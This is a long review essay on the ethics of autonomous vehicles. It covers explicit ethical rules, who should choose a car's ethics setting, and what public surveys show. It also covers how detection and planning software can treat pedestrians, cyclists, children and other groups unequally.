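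Winfield continued to work on ethical robots but remained doubtful about using them. In a signed passage of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he described his research as a scientific attempt to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled on a computer, and said he was sceptical about using such machines in the real world. *Machine Ethics*, a journal editorial he co-wrote the same year, sounds more favourable. It says that ethical autonomous systems are needed because driverless cars and medical diagnosis systems will have to make choices with ethical consequences. In a 2025 talk with "why we probably shouldn't" in its title, he said that no ethical robots yet existed outside the laboratory.

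### Are explicit rules an easier target?

Cars without ethical rules can be hacked too, which is an obvious objection to the 2018 paper. Vanderelst and Winfield accepted this but thought such a car would be far harder to turn into a weapon. In their view, explicit rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because they concentrate control over its behaviour in a few places. In his 2019 passage, Winfield called the few lines that hold the rules "a single point of vulnerability".

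The claim that explicit rules are the easier target is plausible for the robot in the arena, but the experiment did not test it. The claim rests on reasoning about software in general. Testing it would have required a second robot without an Ethical Layer and some measure of how much work it took to make each robot harmful.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) published a partial reply in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They wrote that many machines that cannot reason about ethics are already open to error and corruption, so avoiding ethical reasoning "will not solve this problem". They thought adding it might even make some systems more resilient, but did not say how. Still, they took the Bristol result seriously and argued that if the technique that makes a machine ethical can easily be corrupted to make it unethical, this would weigh heavily against any reason for using it. They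 also warned that a corrupted machine able to give convincing moral explanations could persuade people to accept what it does, a danger the shell game did not cover.

Other replies concern research more than use. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, wrote in the Poulsen collection that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop studying moral machines. Winfield agrees, but has doubts about putting the results of that research into a car.

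The other main objection is that a car without explicit rules still distributes risk, as the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues showed. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the collection, saw only three options for a task that involves moral considerations, such as driving: forbid machines to do it, automate it and ignore those considerations, or build moral considerations into the machine. He preferred the last option.

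This objection applies less to Winfield than it first seems, because he does not recommend a car without values. He uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent is designed not to behave unethically, but it does not reason about ethics. An explicit agent represents ethical rules and uses them to choose what to do. Winfield called implicit agents "not only inevitable but a good thing", and his warning was about explicit ones. In the same collection, Alejandro Rosas took a similar view of crash dilemmas. He argued that the law should constrain the programming and that the car should comply without any moral reasoning of its own.

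A real planner is hard to place on either side of this line. The Munich planner's ethical weights are written down, which sounds explicit, but they share a formula with comfort and progress. Cave and colleagues would probably say that the planner hardly reasons about ethics. In their view, a machine that applies a fixed rule, such as offering insulin when blood sugar reaches a set level, solves only a trivial ethical problem. By that standard, the robot in the shell game did not do much ethical reasoning either. Winfield's argument does not really depend on the label, because he was worried that a few rules controlled so much of the robot's behaviour.

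Winfield's later work shows that keeping values implicit also makes a robot's reasoning harder to examine. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, built a new version of the Ethical Layer with its rules written as logical statements. A recorder logs each decision so that people can examine the robot's reasons afterwards. The team considered explanations of this kind virtually impossible to extract from a neural network. They also used model checking, in which a computer goes through every possible run of a model of the program, to verify that the decision-making part obeyed its rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics served as a simple test case, not as a proposed code for real robots.

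Winfield worried in 2018 about keeping a short list of rules in a known place, but this also lets an inspector check them. Model checking can show that the rules were sound when the engineers finished, but the result no longer applies if someone later changes the rules. Winfield wrote in 2019 that if explicitly ethical machines ever became practical, they should first go to public consultation and then face tougher testing and closer oversight than other robots.

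## Who should choose the setting

Winfield wanted any explicitly ethical machine to go to public consultation before use, but a consultation about cars would first have to settle who should choose the moral rule. Philosophers and lawyers have defended four answers. The owner or passenger could choose through a personal ethics setting. The state could require a mandatory ethics setting, identical in every car, that users cannot change. Engineers could leave out any rule for choosing between lives. Or the state could set a default and let users change it within limits. Nearly all the arguments concern unavoidable crashes, although whoever chooses the rule for a crash could also choose the weights that the car's planning software applies in ordinary traffic.

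### The owner's choice

The philosopher Jason Millar argued in 2015 that the owner should choose the setting. He treated a technology that carries out moral choices as a moral proxy, like a relative who decides for an unconscious patient. A good proxy follows the wishes of the person it represents. According to Contissa and colleagues, Millar concluded that users should keep responsibility for such choices, and that designers "should reasonably strive" to give them the options.

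This argument is most persuasive when the passenger is the one who may die. People disagree about whether anyone has to sacrifice themselves for strangers. *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on the debate (Pan, 2022), summarises the case for personal settings. On this view, neither governments nor carmakers have the moral authority to settle the matter for everyone. With a personal setting, someone who would rather die than kill a pedestrian could set the car accordingly, and a parent could set it to prioritise the child in the back seat.

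Contissa and colleagues also defended the dial on practical grounds. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use one and keep driving themselves, which is probably more dangerous. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would have to compete for buyers who care about their own safety, so cars would protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. A dial would at least let customers who did not want that choose a different setting.

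The main objection is that the passenger's choice also puts other people at risk. A patient who refuses an operation mainly endangers themselves, so the comparison with medicine is weak. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tomislav Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. He argues, following Kant, that a selfish setting treats other people merely as means to the passenger's survival. A customer may use a pizza courier to get dinner because the courier has agreed to this, but the courier has not agreed to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid hitting the back of a truck.

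### Necessity and the choice made in advance

Contissa and colleagues also defended the passenger's choice with an argument from criminal law. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who cause harm to escape a greater or comparable danger. The details vary, but the person must commonly face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and must respond proportionately.

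A human driver who did not create the danger can often plead necessity. If the driver would have to swerve and die to spare a pedestrian, the law may excuse staying on course. Contissa and colleagues think this holds even if several pedestrians die. If the driver is safe but must choose between hitting several pedestrians ahead and one passer-by to the side, the driver may defend staying on course by distinguishing between killing someone by a deliberate act and letting deaths happen.

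A programmer is in a weaker position on both counts. The programmer is in no danger, and has to write the instruction to stay on course as deliberately as the instruction to swerve. Some legal systems extend the defence of necessity to people who act to save others, and there a programmer might defend either instruction when the choice is between one life and another. Elsewhere, either instruction would be an arbitrary choice between two people. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would accept a program that killed several pedestrians to save one passenger. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio also rejected cars programmed to minimise deaths, arguing that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others.

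The dial returns the decision to someone whose own life is at stake. A passenger who selects the egoistic mode has anticipated a danger to themselves, so the defence of necessity may excuse the choice. But the passenger has less protection than a human driver would. Because the passenger set the dial beforehand, letting the car stay on course is as much a decision as making it swerve, and when only third parties are in danger, the car must take the option that causes the fewest deaths. The defence also excludes only criminal liability. The passenger could still owe compensation, and an insurer would probably charge more for the egoistic mode.

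The proportionality requirement further limits the necessity defence. In one example from Contissa and colleagues, a passenger values their own life 99 times as highly as a third party's. Swerving carries a 2% chance of killing the passenger, while staying on course will certainly kill a third party. The car stays on course, although swerving would most likely have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues question whether necessity could excuse a passenger who faced such a small risk.

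The weak point in their analysis is the requirement that the danger be *present*. A passenger who sets the dial at home faces no more danger at that moment than the programmer did. A court might assess the danger at the moment of the crash instead, or it might decide that the passenger had chosen in advance to expose other people to risk. Contissa and colleagues reasoned from general principles and cited no decided case, so a court could well reject their theory that the defence partly returns.

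Patrick Lin had already objected in 2014 that letting customers set the dial does not free the manufacturer from responsibility, because the manufacturer chose to build the dial and chose which positions to offer. Contissa and colleagues accept this for illegal settings, and say that both the passenger and the manufacturer would be liable if the dial allowed one. The manufacturer could remove the illegal positions, but it would then be deciding how selfish its customers may be, which the dial was supposed to leave to customers.

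### A prisoner's dilemma in traffic

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller published the best-known case for a mandatory ethics setting in 2017. They argued that letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. A mandatory setting would then be in the interest of even selfish people.

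Pan gives an example in which a car with two occupants meets a car with one, and everyone in one of the cars must die. If both cars minimise harm, the car with one occupant always gives way and one person dies. If both cars protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, assuming either car is equally likely to be the one whose occupants die.

Each of the three people is equally likely to be in any seat. Johanna, the motorist in the example, therefore has a one-in-three chance of dying if both cars minimise harm and a one-in-two chance if both are selfish. Her chances when the settings differ follow from the same assumptions, and the outcome is again random whenever each car protects its own occupants.

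| Johanna's chance of dying | The other car minimises harm | The other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car protects its occupants | 17% | 50% |

Johanna's overall chance of dying is about 17%. In two cases out of three, she has a companion, and the other car, with one occupant, gives way to them. In the remaining case she is alone, both cars protect their own occupants, and she has an even chance of dying. Her overall risk is therefore half of one third, or one sixth.

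The protective setting cuts Johanna's risk from 33% to 17% if the other car minimises harm, and from 67% to 50% if the other car is protective too. The other owner can reason in the same way, so both choose protection and face a 50% risk, when both could have had 33% by minimising harm. Gogoll and Müller thought that even people who began with a harm-minimising setting would change it once they noticed others taking advantage of them. The result, in a passage Bracanović quotes, would be "a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number". Gogoll and Müller proposed a government-prescribed industry standard that would require manufacturers to minimise the harm to everyone affected.

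The arithmetic is correct for people who all travel by car and are equally likely to be in the fuller one. But pedestrians have no setting to choose, so an owner who protects themselves against pedestrians need not fear that pedestrians will do the same, and the two sides have no bargain that benefits both. Most owners also walk, which gives them some interest in a mandatory rule, but someone who drives everywhere might do better without one. Gogoll and Müller left open whether the people affected should include pedestrians. If they do, the case for a mandatory rule has to rest partly on fairness to people outside the car.

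The argument also depends on what happens when two selfish cars meet. *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Sell, 2023), a thesis in favour of a mandatory setting, considers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Both drivers score 8 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver scores 4 and the other 10. A driver whose opponent will not swerve therefore does better to swerve, scoring 4 instead of 0. If two selfish cars would usually destroy each other, their owners are playing chicken, and free choice need not make every car selfish, though it would still reward the most stubborn owners.

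Sell nevertheless concluded that both games favour a mandatory setting, but warned that human drivers might exploit a car they knew would swerve. Sell also mentioned the milder remedy of making selfish settings more expensive through insurance or taxes. A high enough charge would change Johanna's best choice without forbidding any setting. But richer owners could pay it, and the pedestrians at risk would gain nothing from the payment unless it went to them.

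### Cars without a setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and proposes cars with no pre-programmed rule for choosing one human life over another. He argues that a mandatory setting takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual, and that the state treats the people it sacrifices merely as means, just as a selfish owner would. A German government commission had raised similar objections in 2017. Bracanović goes further, arguing that even utilitarians, the natural supporters of a harm-minimising rule, should reject one.

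He based this on the "survival lottery", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. Everyone receives a number. Whenever two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the patients. The scheme saves lives overall, but people would live in terror of being picked, and many utilitarians would reject it for that reason. Bracanović thinks that a mandatory setting would have a similar effect. A pedestrian would die because she happened to cross a street when the car could save a larger group by killing her. Since almost everyone uses the roads every day, almost everyone would have reason to worry.

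Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. He ranks cars without a setting second and cars with personal settings last. He thinks the additional lives saved do not make up for the moral damage. Many people reject torturing kidnappers or paying ransoms, even though these practices could save lives in some circumstances.

His claim about fear is a prediction, and he offers no evidence for it. He says his aim was conceptual and he was not trying to settle the psychological question. He considers the reply that people already accept the danger of ordinary traffic without much anxiety and might worry less if a rule lowered it. He answers that someone could defend the survival lottery the same way. But the lottery kills a person who was in no danger, whereas the people in Gogoll and Müller's two cars are all in danger already. The comparison is more convincing for a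 passer-by on the pavement whom the car could hit only by swerving.

A car without explicit rules still distributes risk, so the objection to Winfield applies to Bracanović as well. Sebastian Krügel argues that even a simple rule such as braking does not avoid the ethical questions. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, the people ahead bear the risk, and an engineer has decided that they should. Bracanović could answer that he objects only to rules that choose between lives, not to weights for everyday risk. That distinction is hard to apply to a planner like the one from Munich, which uses the same risk estimates to overtake a cyclist and to choose between collisions.

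### Compulsory defaults with limited choice

In *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, Paul Formosa (2022) argues that the law should require certain default settings but allow users limited control. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the arrangement of options affects what people choose. Defaults strongly influence choices because many people never change them. A compulsory default could therefore keep most cars close to a publicly defensible rule, while still letting people with strong convictions act on them.

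A limit on the dial would remove the dilemma in Gogoll and Müller's example. If the law let passengers value their own lives up to one and a half times as highly as a stranger's, a car with one occupant would still give way to a car with two, because two strangers would outweigh one passenger. Only one person would die. The dilemma returns only if passengers may value their own lives more than twice as highly as a stranger's. Although Contissa and colleagues would give passengers a dial, their proposal is close to the hybrid because they would also have the law set a threshold for acceptable selfishness.

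The limit would help much less when the car must choose between one passenger and one pedestrian. If both face the same risk, even a slight preference for the passenger would make the car protect the passenger. Safety-conscious owners would also have a reason to turn the dial as far toward the passenger as the law allowed, so the limit could matter more than the default. Someone in authority would have to choose both, so Bracanović's objection to the state deciding between lives and Lin's point about the maker's responsibility for the settings it offers would still apply.

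### What people tell researchers

The four positions rest on different assumptions about what people want. Millar's position appeals to those who want a say, Gogoll and Müller expect owners to choose selfishly, and Contissa and colleagues fear that buyers would refuse an impartial car. The best-known evidence is a set of online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan.

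Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, summarise the results, in which three quarters of the participants said that driverless cars should minimise the number of victims. Support was particularly strong when this would save many people, such as ten, and it weakened but did not disappear when participants imagined a family member in the car. But few wanted to buy such a car, and imagining their family in it made them even more reluctant. According to Contissa and colleagues, most also disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise harm.

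Respondents' answers depended on how the researchers described the crash. Students can read the original paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, in an annotated edition, Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, which introduces the problem with the question of whether people would buy a car that sacrifices a passenger to save ten others. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reproduces a more vivid scenario as a prompt for language models. The respondent and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can kill all 20, or hit a barrier and plunge into the river with its occupants, so someone is certain to die either way. The respondent then says which action is more moral, which approach is appropriate for a vehicle, and how likely they would be to buy a car that stays on course.

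The Moral Machine, whose results appeared in 2018, also used scenarios with certain outcomes, but on a far larger scale. Its participants' strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants in a group of mainly Western countries had a much stronger preference for saving the most lives than those in an Eastern group that included Japan and China, who were more inclined to save pedestrians.

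Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray criticised the Moral Machine experiment for forcing people to choose. They surveyed 4,188 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and added the option of treating both groups equally. About 40% chose it, even when one group was larger. The Moral Machine team replied with answers from 585,531 people in another part of the project, who still preferred to save the most lives and showed no preference for protecting passengers. The reply makes it likely that the preference for saving more people is real. The critics' concern remains, however, because a form with only two options records a preference even for someone who refuses on principle to compare lives.

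The participants may also not represent the public, because they were website visitors who chose to take part, and collecting 40 million answers does not correct for that self-selection. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* repeats the objection that trolley problems are a poor model of driving, which applies to the experiment as well. A person's answer to the dilemma may not show what they think about a car leaving a cyclist slightly more room.

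Takaguchi and colleagues found 13 earlier studies of public opinion on such trade-offs. Most found that people preferred saving the most lives, but only two covered what people would buy. One was Bonnefon's. In the other, 580 people in China showed no moral preference between saving the most lives and saving the occupants, but were willing to pay more for a car that saved the occupants. None of the 13 examined whether giving people a choice would affect how many bought a driverless car.

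### A compulsory setting and the willingness to buy

Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom in spring 2021 and 346 in Japan the following winter. They told participants that driverless cars would prevent 90% to 94% of accidents and cost the same as other cars. They then described one program that would always save pedestrians, one that would always save the occupants and one that would always save the greater number.

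| | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy a driverless car, before any program was described | 74% | 82% |
| Most popular program for all cars | Save the greater number, 55.3% | Save pedestrians, 54.6% |
| Most popular program for one's own car | Save the greater number, 45.7% | Save pedestrians, 56.9% |
| Would choose to save occupants if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
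| Would choose to save pedestrians if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74.3% |
| Likely to buy if every car had the same program | 47%, for saving occupants | 60%, for saving pedestrians |

Unlike Bonnefon's participants, these respondents mostly wanted to buy the kind of car they approved of, at least until the researchers mentioned their families. They then shifted towards protecting the occupants or the pedestrians, depending on where they imagined the child. So the selfishness that Gogoll and Müller expected may often be concern for a relative, which does not always favour the passenger.

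All three compulsory programs made people less willing to buy a driverless car. Only 11.8% of the British sample and 13.6% of the Japanese were likely to buy one whichever program the state imposed. In a separate exercise, respondents chose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices. British respondents disliked replacing the program that saves the greater number with one that saves pedestrians as much as they disliked a £10,700 price increase. Japanese respondents liked the same change as much as a £4,180 discount.

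Takaguchi and colleagues concluded from this that a compulsory program designed to save the most lives in crashes could lead to more deaths overall, because fewer people would give up driving themselves. They call this a utility paradox. On the survey's premises, the effect would be large. If driverless cars prevent 90% of crashes and everyone drives the same amount, a fall in take-up from 74% to 47% would raise the number of crashes from about a third of today's level to about 58%. Driverless cars would account for fewer than one in ten of those crashes, so even a perfect rule for them could not offset the increase.

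They recommended a personal setting, at least at first, but raised the possibility of making a program compulsory once driverless cars had largely replaced human-driven ones. They accepted that the argument for a personal setting would fail if governments banned human driving. A compulsory program that saves pedestrians might reduce sales less in Japan than any compulsory program would in Britain, so the case for choice is weaker in Japan.

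The survey is weaker evidence for personal settings than the paradox suggests. Takaguchi and colleagues inferred how many people would buy a car with a choice of programs from how many would buy one under at least one of the compulsory programs, about 77% in the United Kingdom and 79% in Japan. They never asked about a choice directly, and each question described a world where every car had the same program. Someone who would buy a pedestrian-saving car in that world may feel differently if the neighbours can set theirs to save themselves, which is the situation Gogoll and Müller warned about.

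The fall from 74% to 47% may also be partly due to the order of the questions. Respondents answered the question behind the first figure before they read descriptions of cars that would let their occupants or pedestrians die, and simply thinking about such deaths may have made some of them less keen. The researchers also asked them to ignore liability, although a personal setting could make an owner liable for a death and raise the insurance premium. Both samples came from online panels and were fairly small, and nearly two thirds of the British respondents were women.

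### What stated preferences can and cannot show

Surveys are good at detecting disagreement. If British and Japanese respondents want different programs, a single worldwide setting would probably be unpopular somewhere. In a 2026 review of the field, Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that no single ethical system for these cars could be accepted by everyone. Surveys can also show how easily opinions change. A lawmaker who saw only the answers about a relative in the car would form a different impression of British opinion from one who saw only the answers about a relative on foot.

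These studies less reliably predict what people will do. Nobody in them spent money or rode in the car, and few people have ever had to think about which stranger their car should hit. A buyer in a showroom would also compare price, range and comfort, and might never open the menu with the ethics setting. People's reluctance to buy an impartial car could fade once such cars had a good safety record, or grow after one widely reported death.

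The certainty of death in most of the questions may exaggerate the conflict between passengers and everyone else. Krügel's survey of a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany used interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked about risk rather than certain death. Participants wanted more than collision avoidance and were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the social dilemma may be milder when nobody has to agree to certain death. The finding matters for the choice between the four positions because compulsion is harder to justify if many people would share risk voluntarily. However, it is easier to accept a little more risk in a survey than on a real journey.

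Even perfect knowledge of public opinion would not show which rule is right. Bracanović compares the question to euthanasia and capital punishment, where a majority in a referendum does not settle the moral argument. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, leave the decision about dilemmas to the public. But a public decision would need more than a questionnaire, because respondents usually answer within minutes and hear no opposing arguments. Takaguchi and colleagues also wanted some kind of democratic process, informed by ethical reasoning, to determine how cars should value lives.

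The question about buying has become less central because most driverless rides in 2026 are in robotaxis, where a company owns the car and the passenger orders one trip at a time. The passenger may not know what the setting is. A survey of car buyers cannot show whether someone who needs a ride would turn it down because of the setting.

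## How a setting can be unfair to people outside the car

Passengers can refuse to ride in a robotaxi they distrust, but pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose whether it passes them. Its software can be unfair to them in several ways. It may openly give more weight to the passenger's safety. A rule that favours nobody as written may still put more risk on one group than on another. And a rule that gives everyone equal weight will not protect people whom the sensors fail to detect.

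### Selfish weights

Contissa and colleagues describe a selfish passenger who sets the Ethical Knob, the proposed dial for a personal ethics setting, to give the passenger's life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's 0.05. Going straight will certainly kill the pedestrian, so it scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Swerving carries a 10% chance of killing the passenger, so it scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The car chooses the option with the lower score and kills the pedestrian. In 100 such situations, 100 pedestrians would die to spare about ten passengers.

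In the 99-to-1 case, with a 2% risk to the passenger, swerving scores 0.0198 and going straight scores 0.01, so the car goes straight. Over 100 such cases, 100 pedestrians would die to save about two passengers. When going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian, the car will not swerve if the risk to its passenger is greater than the pedestrian's weight divided by the passenger's. That limit is 5.3% at the first setting and about 1% at the second. No planner is likely to estimate a risk of death to within one percentage point, so at 99 to 1 almost any doubt about the passenger's safety in a swerve would keep the car going straight.

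In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) imagines a customer who sets the car "to jealously value his life over all others". In a survey that Lin cited, 44% of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. Those who wanted a personal setting would not necessarily choose the most selfish one.

Contissa and colleagues do not give a number for their legal limit on selfishness. A legislature or a safety regulator could fix a maximum ratio before anyone sold such a car, and pedestrians would have a vote or a chance to object. A court could rule only after someone was hurt, and only on the ratio in that case. Limits would probably differ between countries, so a car might have to change its setting at the border.

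Contissa and colleagues' other remedy is for insurers to charge more for a selfish setting, or cover less, because it makes injuries to third parties more likely. They describe the problem as moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays for the consequences. If all owners paid the same premium, those with impartial settings would subsidise those with selfish ones.

A higher premium would end the subsidy if the insurer knew the setting and was told of every change to it. But it might not change many owners' minds. If such a dilemma arose once in a billion miles and a death cost the insurer £2 million, an owner who drove 10,000 miles a year would pay an extra £20 a year. Reducing the cover seems worse, because the victim's family could go without compensation if the owner had no money.

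### The rider with the helmet

A rule can also be unfair without favouring the passenger, as when a harm-minimising car hits the motorcyclist with the helmet. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter in the German collection *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin points out that the helmet makes little difference to the car or its occupants but a great difference to the rider.

Suppose the crash would kill the rider without a helmet in 80% of cases and the rider with one in 50%. Over 100 such crashes, the harm-minimising rule would result in 50 deaths, and choosing at random in about 65. A car following Leben's rule, which gives priority to whoever has the worst chance of survival, would also hit the rider with the helmet every time, so replacing the utilitarian method with his would not help that rider.

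The careful rider wears a helmet to avoid injury, and the car hits them because they are wearing it. Lin worried that this might lead some motorcyclists to stop wearing helmets. That seems unlikely, because a helmet protects its wearer in every other kind of crash and the dilemma would be extremely rare. The setting is unfair to the careful rider even if nobody changes their behaviour.

Readers of a robotics website apparently preferred to leave the matter to chance, according to Robohub's *Autonomous car poll participants choose random chance over informed decision* (2014). Because respondents chose to take part, the poll is poor evidence of what the public thinks. Robohub also reported Lin's view that code that makes a car hit one kind of object rather than another resembles a targeting algorithm. A human driver in the same position usually reacts by instinct, but an engineer chooses the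 rule in advance.

The same poll included a choice between a large SUV and a compact car. A harm-minimising car would probably hit the SUV, whose occupants have more metal around them. This is easier to defend than hitting the rider with the helmet, because a heavy vehicle, unlike a helmet, protects its occupants partly by increasing the danger to whoever it collides with.

Engineers could avoid the helmet problem by withholding helmet data from the planner, as the Munich team did with age and gender. The car would then treat riders with and without helmets alike, but some riders who might have lived would die. Engineers could not withhold data on every difference between road users, because a planner that could not distinguish a cyclist from a lorry would be useless.

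### Small shifts over many trips

The helmet case is rare, but a car makes the same kind of choice every time it picks its position in the lane. *The ethics of autonomous driving*, an essay from the conference organiser Horasis, asks whether a car should drive closer to a single cyclist to lower the risk of hitting another car with four people in it.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, call this a statistical trolley problem. There is no dilemma when one car passes one cyclist, but a fleet that passes cyclists a billion times will have some crashes whatever it does, and its lane position helps determine who is in them. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Fitting one therefore also moves harm from one group to another without selecting any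 particular victim.

A rule that minimises the total number of crashes could be unfair to people outside the car. In an example with invented figures, a fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year, with oncoming traffic on the other side.

| Crashes per year | Middle of the lane | 20 cm closer to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| With cyclists | 200 | 300 |
| With oncoming vehicles | 400 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 550 |

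The rule selects the position closer to the cyclist because that position prevents 50 crashes, but it also causes 100 more crashes with cyclists. An investigator looking at any one of those 300 crashes could not tell whether it would have happened anyway, and a video of an ordinary pass would show nothing wrong. Somebody would have to count the crashes by type of road user to see the unfairness.

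Counting injuries in each group does not require access to the source code, and it works equally well for a planner with written weights and for one that learned from recordings. But serious injuries are rare, so a small fleet may have to drive for years before a difference between groups can be distinguished from chance. By then the manufacturer may have replaced the software several times.

### People the sensors miss

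Equal weights help only the people the car detects. Someone the sensors miss is left out of the cost function, which in effect gives that person a weight of zero. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) investigated whether detectors miss some groups more often than others. They tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images, on 8,311 street photographs from four public datasets. Four of the detectors specialised in pedestrians, and the other four also found objects such as cars.

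Two annotators independently labelled the people in the photographs by age and gender, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels. One dataset already had skin-tone labels for 3,513 people. The researchers left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, so the people in the test should have been fairly easy to see.

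The first version of the paper reported large gaps by age and skin tone. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, kept only the age gap.

| Average over eight detectors | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Gap between adults and children | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Gap between light and dark skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points (not statistically significant) |

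The original average gap between skin tones came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. YOLOX missed 8% of light-skinned people and 39% of dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet's figures were similar. None of the other six detectors had a gap of more than 3.4 percentage points, and three missed light-skinned people slightly more often. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people.

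King's College London had already announced both gaps in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and news outlets repeated them. The researchers have since revised their skin-tone result, so the 2023 figure is out of date.

The age gap is much better supported. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Only 591 of the age labels were for children, so the researchers repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap persisted. They attribute it to children being smaller and taking up fewer pixels, which makes them harder to detect. In the first version, the average age gap grew from 22 points by day to nearly 27 at night. Detectors also missed women 3.5 points more often than men at night, although there was almost no difference by day.

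By the revised averages, a detector finds 56% of children and 76% of adults. A rule that weights everyone equally would then count a child's safety, on average, for roughly 74% as much as an adult's, although no engineer chose that ratio. This overstates the problem for a real car, which receives many images a second and often has laser or radar sensors as well. A child missed in one image may be detected in the next. Still, a child who is hard to see because of size or poor light may stay hard to see for several images in a row, possibly until it is too late for the car to stop.

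The study tested only research detectors, so it is uncertain whether cars on the road have the same weakness. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, pointed out in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color* that manufacturers do not disclose their detection software. Since they usually build it on the same open-source systems, Zhang was "quite sure" that it had the same bias. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company may have trained its own detector on far more pictures of children.

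Later work found that posture also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. A program labelled each person's posture from marked points on the body, such as knees and elbows. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, held their arms straight or stood side-on to the camera. The side-on result is the most worrying, because people crossing in front of a car usually appear in profile. Hiding the lower body, as a parked car might, reduced detection more than hiding the head.

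Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test age or skin tone, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the revised figures. They do cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, compared with about 1.8 times in the revised paper by Li and colleagues. The size of the gap evidently varies with the detectors and photographs, but detectors missed children more often than adults in both studies.

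The 2025 study also shows that an ordinary engineering parameter can determine how many people a car fails to detect. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the engineer decides how high the score must be for the car to act on it. A detector called ALFNet missed 7% of people with no minimum score and 61% with a minimum of 0.75. A lower minimum also produces more false alarms, which can make a car brake for nothing, so an engineer who raises the minimum for a smoother ride accepts more risk to pedestrians.

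Making detectors more accurate overall may also reduce the unfairness. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the 2025 study, also had the smallest gaps between postures. But even an accurate detector can treat groups unequally. In the first version of the 2023 paper, Faster R-CNN was the most accurate detector for both age groups, yet it missed 28% of children compared with 7% of adults. It did far better with children than any of the specialized pedestrian detectors, but it was still about four times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

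### Seen but not given way to

A car may also detect someone and still not stop. American studies have found that human drivers are less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who wait about 32% longer to cross. Some developers want to use language models for driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether these models show similar biases.

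For the first test, a model described real street photographs in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers checked the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of gender and kept 3,157 of them. They then made copies of each description that differed only in the pedestrian's stated traits, such as gender, religion or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians of unstated gender but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed, while Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of them and for at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category.

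Some of these effects are tiny. GPT-4o stopped nearly every time, and its statistically significant differences between religious groups were around half a percentage point. Part of Qwen-3's drop may also come from the mention of any personal detail, since it stopped most often when the text gave no gender. But a car that stops less often when given an irrelevant detail about a pedestrian is unsafe, even if the drop is the same for every group.

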